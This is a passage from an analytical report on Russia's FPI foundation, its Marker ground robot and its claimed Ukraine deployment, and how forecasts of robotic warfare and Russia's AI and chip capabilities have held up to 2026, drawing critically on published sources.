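The best-documented driving trial took place in the same region in the winter of 2020–2021. A wheeled Marker received the coordinates of a destination and drove 30 kilometres by itself through snow-covered forest and steppe. According to an FPI statement in Defence Blog's *Russia unveils new modular unmanned ground vehicle*, the trip took an hour and a half, so it averaged 20 kilometres an hour. Army Recognition reported that neural-network algorithms kept the vehicle on its route and helped it avoid obstacles. FPI planned later runs of 50, 100 and 200 kilometres.

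At the time, FPI said Marker could operate for 48 hours on surfaced roads and up to 24 hours on rough ground. The later *Footage Emerges of Tests of the Long-Awaited "Marker" Combat Robot with "Cornet"* (www1.ru, 2025) gives its endurance as 60 hours or a thousand kilometres, and its top speed as 80 kilometres an hour on wheels and 70 on tracks. Tracks wear out several times faster than wheels but cope better with snow and soft ground.

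Driving 30 kilometres across unprepared, snowy country is a real achievement for a driverless vehicle, if FPI's account is accurate, but it is far from a combat test. Samuel Bendett, an analyst at CNA, writes in *Russian UGV developments influenced by Ukraine War* (2024) that Russia tested its pre-war ground robots mostly in fairly safe, controlled conditions, where no enemy could destroy them. He adds that Marker's trials in small swarms, held between 2019 and 2021, were brief.

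Marker was also used outside the army. In 2021 Rogozin reported that a security version had begun to patrol the Vostochny spaceport in the Russian Far East, sometimes under remote control and sometimes autonomously. Such a machine is better suited to patrolling a spaceport than to an assault, because the routes are known and it is not normally under fire.

### Did Marker fight in Ukraine?

The claims about Ukraine came mainly from Rogozin, not Grigoriev. By January 2023 Rogozin had lost his post at Roscosmos and led the "Tsar's Wolves", a volunteer group that tried to improve Russian forces' technology. On 15 January he told TASS that Marker robots would soon be tested in Ukraine, according to Popular Science's *Russia's robot tanklet is being pitched as an anti-armor tool* (2023).

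He followed this with a video of two Markers coming off trucks. *Bureaucrat's Gambit* (Modern War Institute, 2023) reported that he promised to load images of targets and combat algorithms into the vehicles and arm them against tanks. The likely targets were the American Abrams and German Leopard tanks that Western countries were giving Ukraine. Russian state media said that volunteers, not the regular army, would carry out the coming trial in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine. The trial was to include a combat exercise with anti-tank weapons and a stationary observation post with a tethered drone.

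Bendett found no sign of the tests in official media or on the pro-Russian Telegram channels that had advertised Marker's arrival, and by May 2024 there was still no further information about it from the front. The video is evidence that someone delivered two vehicles, but not that they fought. Bendett thinks any tests probably took place in relative secrecy and in a controlled setting. He also notes that a vehicle of Marker's size would have been an easy target for small attack drones.

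Other statements from 2023 suggest the weapon was not ready. In late March Rogozin said Marker armed with the Kornet, an anti-tank missile with a range of up to 5.5 kilometres, would go straight into serial production after tests at a Russian proving ground. In mid-May Dudorov told TASS that engineers were still fine-tuning its use of small arms, grenade launchers and the Kornet. New footage in January 2025 showed Marker again being tested with the missile.

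### The case for prototypes as research

In February 2021, two years before Rogozin's campaign, Grigoriev had described a different purpose for Marker. He told TASS that it was meant to test technologies, including those for third-, fourth- and fifth-generation robots, and that "specific machines will be eventually developed by the Ministry of Defense". Popular Science's *Russia's Marker robot is a testbed for its next-gen military tech* also described Marker as a long-term bet whose benefits would come mainly through later machines.

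The argument is sound for a research agency. Discovering that a turret jams or a camera fails in fog is cheaper with five experimental vehicles than after the army has bought five hundred, so a machine that never enters service can still be worth its cost. The argument fits Marker better than FEDOR, because Grigoriev called Marker experimental before anyone could say it had failed, whereas in 2015 he had said what FEDOR would be able to do and by when. Just before FEDOR's flight, Dudorov defended it in similar terms, as a source of technologies that rescuers could use over the coming decades.

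But the defence could excuse almost any disappointing robot unless later machines use what the engineers learned. The best evidence that they did so with FEDOR is Teledroid, which has the same maker and also copies an operator in a suit. Teledroid has no legs, which reflects the main lesson of the 2019 flight, although engineers could have foreseen without a flight that walking legs are little help in weightlessness. Teledroid may not derive from FEDOR alone, because Rogozin said after FEDOR's return that the next robot would draw on groundwork from other, suspended projects.

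The link to rescue work, FEDOR's original purpose, is much weaker. The Emergencies Ministry did not take up the technology, and Dudorov described an offer to Rosatom but no robot working in a nuclear plant. It is also unclear whether any agency that asked about the brain-computer interface adopted it.

Marker's clearest practical result is its patrol of the spaceport. Its influence on other military robots is harder to trace. Bendett's example is the BRG-1, a small transport and evacuation vehicle that Russian state media say has served in Ukraine in limited numbers. The BRG-1 was remotely controlled, but in October 2023 state media announced that it might later receive AI, which Bendett says "likely builds on" Marker's work in machine vision. This is an informed guess about a planned upgrade, and it is weaker evidence than a camera, program or turret from Marker on a vehicle already in service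 would be.

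## How the forecast and the technology race have turned out

Marker may never have fought in Ukraine, but many other unmanned machines have, and their record is the best test so far of Grigoriev's forecast. The war shows which way armies are moving and how much their machines still depend on people, but it can't yet prove the forecast wrong because he gave no date for it.

### Are soldiers leaving the battlefield?

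By mid-April 2026 Ukrainian robots had captured a Russian position. *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, treats this as a milestone but argues that, for the foreseeable future, ground robots will matter most in supporting infantry. Ukraine already uses them extensively to evacuate the wounded, carry supplies to the front, and lay and clear mines. These trips are dangerous for human drivers because Russian forces can see and hit almost anything that moves within 20 kilometres of the front line. A small robot is cheaper and harder to spot than a crewed vehicle, and Ukraine, which is short of soldiers, can replace a lost robot.

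Fighting as infantry is harder, partly because most ground robots run on wheels or tracks. These are simple, cheap and easy to repair, but they get stuck in places where soldiers can climb, jump or wade through. Holding a position is also harder than capturing it, because a robot left in a trench needs power. CSR North-West's slides of March 2026 list weak batteries and easily detected engines among the obstacles to using robots in large numbers.

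In the same slides, the Russian think tank CSR North-West reports that small demolition robots and vehicles of up to 500 kilograms, armed with machine guns, grenade launchers or anti-tank missiles, are already in use and have proved effective. Developers built many of these on their own initiative. Robotic tanks and infantry fighting vehicles exist as prototypes, and CSR North-West expects most specialised units to have them in five to ten years. The slides contain no figures on how many robots are at the front or how often they succeed, so the claim that they have proved effective is only the think tank's opinion.

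Aerial drones have changed the war more, and in their case Grigoriev's idea of robots working inside reconnaissance-strike systems has held up well. In 2015 he told PIR Center that FPI was developing a concept of "network-centric" war, which would link everyone in the fight to gain an information advantage. CSR North-West estimates that the time from finding a target to hitting it fell from hours before the 2020s to minutes in 2022–2026.

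But faster strikes have not emptied the battlefield. CSR North-West compares the result to the trench deadlock of the First World War, because drones reveal any large gathering of troops and attackers suffer far heavier losses than they planned. It hopes robots will break the deadlock. A commander who would refuse to send a crew on a moderately risky attack might send machines even if they had little chance of success, and could keep trying. This argument is reasonable, but one captured position is not enough to show that robots can break the deadlock.

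Operators are in danger too. The Kyiv-based analyst Sokolov, in *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, describes how Rubicon, a drone unit set up by the Russian defence minister Andrei Belousov, hunts Ukrainian drone crews. It picks up their control signals, locates the source and passes the position to the artillery. An operator may survive the loss of a robot, as RAND points out, but still be killed because the next robot's control signal reveals their position. RAND also notes that remotely operated robots do not drastically reduce the number of people an army needs.

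Grigoriev forecast that soldiers would become operators and leave the battlefield. The evidence up to spring 2026 supports the first part much better than the second. The question would be easier to settle with figures on how many soldiers each side keeps in its forward positions from year to year, how its losses divide between infantry and operators, and how many positions robots have both taken and held without people.

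### Do machines still depend on operators?

Most ground robots in Ukraine have operators who steer them over a radio link, which bad weather, a hill or enemy jamming can interrupt. A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies the robot uses, so the operator's commands don't get through or the camera picture disappears. Some operators instead use a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam. But the robot can go no farther than the cable reaches, and shrapnel or rough ground may cut the cable.

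Designers can avoid the problem by automating some of the operator's work, and they have gone furthest with drones. In *Russia at the Forefront of Front-Line AI*, the journalist Buksha (2025) describes how a drone can navigate without satellite signals, which an enemy can falsify. The crew loads satellite images before take-off. In flight, the drone's software compares the camera's view with these images, recognises landmarks and corrects the route. It can cope with some changes on the ground, such as a burnt forest or a destroyed bridge. Near the target, it uses an ordinary or thermal camera to recognise and follow a vehicle.

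If a person marks a lorry on the screen and the drone steers itself for the last few hundred metres, the drone has taken over only the aiming. Buksha writes that the software can make all the decisions, including detecting the target. That would make the drone an autonomous weapon, but she names no drone that has done this in combat.

Russia has some of this technology in service. Sokolov cites the V2U, a reconnaissance drone that uses a small Nvidia computer to navigate without satellites, and says it can coordinate in a swarm. But Buksha wrote in June 2025 that swarms able to attack together were still prototypes, and that Rostec was trying to develop the AI to manage them. Both could be right if the V2U only keeps track of the other drones in its swarm, which is much easier than dividing up targets during an attack.

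Other claims are harder to check. In August 2025 an unnamed defence-industry source told TASS that all new drone models in the combat zone had "AI-powered automatic target locking" and could reach the target without an operator. The word "locking" suggests that a person may still pick the target first. Sokolov also repeats Russian reports of AI in the Tor-M2U air defence system, the Su-57 fighter and the S-70 Okhotnik heavy drone. These reports show where Russia wants to use AI, but not how well it works.

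Autonomy is harder on the ground than in the air because a drone meets few obstacles, while a ground robot has to deal with craters, mud and wire. RAND points out that the necessary computing power must either be on board, which makes the robot more expensive and complex, or be supplied remotely over the same vulnerable link. So far, ground robots mostly use autonomy for specific tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions for the operator.

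CSR North-West uses a five-level scale, from full remote control to fully autonomous machines acting as a group. It puts today's machines at levels one to three. At level three, a machine carries out a mission by itself, and a person steps in when something goes wrong. No machine in any field has reached level five, which the think tank expects only after 2035.

CSR North-West's interim solution to the limit on how many robots one person can steer is for the operator to set goals for a group, while each robot keeps its course, avoids collisions and returns by itself. One person might then control five to ten machines. In 2015 the makers of Unicum announced software for ten robots, but CSR North-West still treats group control as a task for the next ten years, which suggests that the announcement came long before the technology was ready for general use.

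Grigoriev's picture of operators working with machines therefore fits 2026 better than the "man-made operator" that his deputy Garbuk expected between 2022 and 2025. But Grigoriev's word "operator" could cover almost any division of work between people and machines. Captured drones would be better evidence than industry statements, because their software and flight records could show whether a person chose the target and whether the link to the operator was working at impact. Comparing hit rates with and without a link, under the same jamming, would show how much the onboard software adds.

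### Grigoriev on the United States and China

Grigoriev is known to have said almost nothing publicly about either country, though he may have said more in other Russian interviews. He names neither in his long 2015 conversation with PIR Center. He comes closest when he says he suspected IBM of exaggerating what Watson could do, but that remark is about one American company's publicity and is little evidence of his view of American research.

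Grigoriev was also cool towards the arms race in hypersonic technology, meaning flight at more than five times the speed of sound. He thought people paid "unjustifiably much attention" to it and that developing a vehicle to use it was too expensive for the time being. The journal's editors, rather than Grigoriev, warn in their introduction to the interview of an unacceptable shift in the military balance if others introduce new technologies first.

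There is therefore no known forecast by Grigoriev about the race with the United States and China, but we can still check whether Russia has narrowed the gap that FPI was supposed to help close.

### Research, chips and money

Russia was behind in AI before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Nocetti (2020), writing for the French institute Ifri, called it an "outsider" compared with the two leaders. Fortune (2022), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported fewer than 50 peer-reviewed Russian AI papers in 2019. That count probably covers only some kinds of paper, since it is very low for a country with many strong technical universities. A 2021 study for the Russian government, which Buksha summarises, found a shortage of key staff, little venture capital, dependence on imports and a weak link between ideas and finished products. FPI had been working on that last problem in defence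 for eight years.

The war worsened Russia's position in AI. The country still had some promising work in February 2022, and an anonymous expert close to the AI team at Sber, the state-owned bank, told RFE/RL (2025) that Russia had had a chance to become a world leader in image generation. The United States and the European Union then restricted sales of semiconductors, advanced computing and technologies with both civilian and military uses. Nvidia stopped selling its chips in Russia and many specialists left, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Wants Russia to Win the Artificial Intelligence Race* (2024).

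Later comparisons put Russia far behind. It ranked 31st of 83 countries in Tortoise Media's 2024 Global AI Index, with the United States first and China second. In March 2025 its flagship language model, GigaChat MAX, trailed American and Chinese models, according to CSET's *While the US and China compete for AI dominance* (2025). In December 2025 a government-created centre at Moscow's Higher School of Economics put the lag in generative AI at three to five years. This estimate deserves more weight than most because officials have little reason to exaggerate the gap.

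The gap is wider in chips. Russia hopes to master 28-nanometre production, a technology from 2011, by 2030, while the leading AI chips use 3-nanometre processes. The nanometre figure is a label for a generation of manufacturing, and chips from newer generations fit more transistors into the same area and do more calculations for the same electricity. According to an undated article by KCSI, a British centre for the study of intelligence, Russia's domestic chip production lags 13-fold behind China's and 33-fold behind that of the United States, and its AI research capacity trails theirs by 20 to 30 times. It is unclear whether the chip figures refer to the number of chips, their speed or something else, so they give only a rough idea of the gap.

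Figures for state spending conflict as well. The Moscow Times puts federal money under the 2019 AI strategy at 66 billion roubles, then about $1 billion, while Buksha gives 56.8 billion for the period to 2024. She reports that by 2023 the plan had been cut to 24.6 billion roubles until 2030, and expected funding from outside the budget had fallen from 160 billion to 14 billion. That is roughly 3 billion roubles of federal money a year, yet The Moscow Times' *Russia-China Alliance Would Build Artificial Intelligence for Dictators* (2024) reports 5.2 billion roubles ($57 million) for AI research in 2024 alone. The totals may cover different programmes, and Buksha suspects that Russia does not publish some of its spending. None of them is close to what a country would need to compete with the United States or China across the whole field.

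### Imported chips and the new armaments programme

Russia gets around part of the problem by importing chips through intermediaries. In December 2025 the Russian firm Delta Computers presented the Delta Sprut XL as the country's most powerful AI platform. According to its data sheet, it runs on Intel processors and can hold up to 20 Nvidia H200 accelerators, which sanctions ban from export to Russia. The firm's founder, Andrei Chernyshev, had admitted in May 2025 that "unfortunately, for now, we are on foreign chips". The data sheet doesn't show how many accelerators Russia has managed to buy. Buksha estimates that the grey market keeps Russia two to three years behind, because the chips sold there are mostly older models.

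This matters less at the front than in a data centre. Training a large language model takes thousands of powerful chips running for weeks. A drone only has to run a small, already trained program that recognises vehicles or landmarks, and one cheap module can do that. Buksha therefore considers Russia "quite competitive" in military AI despite its weakness in civilian AI. Software is also easier to import than chips. KCSI describes how APT28, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence, used malware that relied on a Chinese language model to write its commands during attacks.

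This approach is vulnerable because it depends on foreign suppliers. Russian drones use Nvidia and Xilinx processors and Chinese laser rangefinders, and Sokolov doubts that Russia can greatly expand an AI industry that relies on smuggled hardware. He also contrasts Russia's habit of adding commercial parts to cheap airframes with the more fundamental work in the United States and parts of China. The cheap method may be enough for a war of attrition, at least while Russia can still get the parts.

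Moscow's official plans go much further. The State Armaments Programme for 2027–2036, which the Kremlin finalised in late December 2025, provides for AI in strategic nuclear forces, space systems, air defence, communications, electronic warfare, command systems, unmanned robots and some weapons. Sokolov worries about experiments with AI in nuclear command, a danger Rogozin warned about in 2016. The reported aims are broad, and it is unclear how much money or how many weapons each involves. A month before the Kremlin finalised the programme, Putin called critical dependence on foreign AI "unacceptable" and ordered the creation of a central AI headquarters.

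Present evidence suggests that Russia can compete with the two leaders in some low-cost battlefield uses of AI, but not in chips or large models. A count of the advanced accelerators working in Russia and independent tests of its best models would show whether it is closing the gap in those two areas. Tracking the share of Russian-made electronics in captured drones over several years would show how long Russian forces at the front could manage without imported electronics.

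### FPI's part since 2022

Before the invasion, FPI was near the centre of Russian military AI. In an interview with Mind Matters (2020), Bendett named it first of the country's two main lines of effort in developing the technology. Since then, other organisations have done more of the visible work. The Defence Ministry runs Rubicon, and Rostec makes the Lancet and Kub attack drones and works on swarms. Kronstadt makes the Orion drone, and the Special Technology Center makes the widely used Orlan-10. FPI does not appear as a developer in a table of Russian drones from the British think tank Chatham House, which draws on a 2021 study. But the table lists finished aircraft, so a foundation that stops at demonstrators could easily be left out.

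In 2022, volunteers and small workshops made up for the shortage with improvised production, which CSR North-West describes as a forced measure because the regular structures were not ready. Mass supply of drones followed in 2023, and civilian technology began to pass to the defence industry, reversing the earlier direction. This is an uncomfortable result for FPI, which had spent a decade preparing for future wars. But Grigoriev had told PIR Center in 2015 that the development work between FPI's research and serial production did "not depend on us in any way", so at least part of the responsibility for the shortage belongs to the ministry and the manufacturers.

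Grigoriev left the foundation at some point after February 2021, so he may have had little to do with its wartime work. By early 2025 its general director was Maksim Vakshtein, who gave a long interview to the journal *Elektronika* that winter.

Vakshtein said that, besides paying for research, FPI hosted a committee that advised the Ministry of Industry and Trade on which electronics projects to support. FPI was also starting to pay teams of 15 to 20 experts to plan the development of fields such as microelectronics and optoelectronics. He acknowledged that Russia was well behind in some areas and depended heavily on foreign equipment, materials and components. FPI and the ministry were discussing a project to build Russian lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips. He compared the task to the atomic or space programme.

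This work addresses a more basic weakness than robots do, but it will take years to help anyone at the front. A project to make infrared sensor arrays is closer to military use, since drones and night sights need them. FPI planned to go from a new manufacturing technology to a device that users could test in real conditions in three years. Vakshtein also gave a rare indication of how much risk the foundation accepts. He said that only a handful of projects had failed because "physics was against" them, and that in most cases FPI adjusted the work, sometimes settling for lower performance that was still useful. Adjusting projects this way is sensible, but so few outright failures are surprising for high-risk research.

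FPI's most direct link to the drone war is a neural network for hitting moving targets, which the head of its AI centre announced in May 2026. Nobody has said how many drones carry it. A production contract naming the network, or a copy of it in a drone recovered from the battlefield, would be much stronger evidence of FPI's influence than its patent and licence totals.
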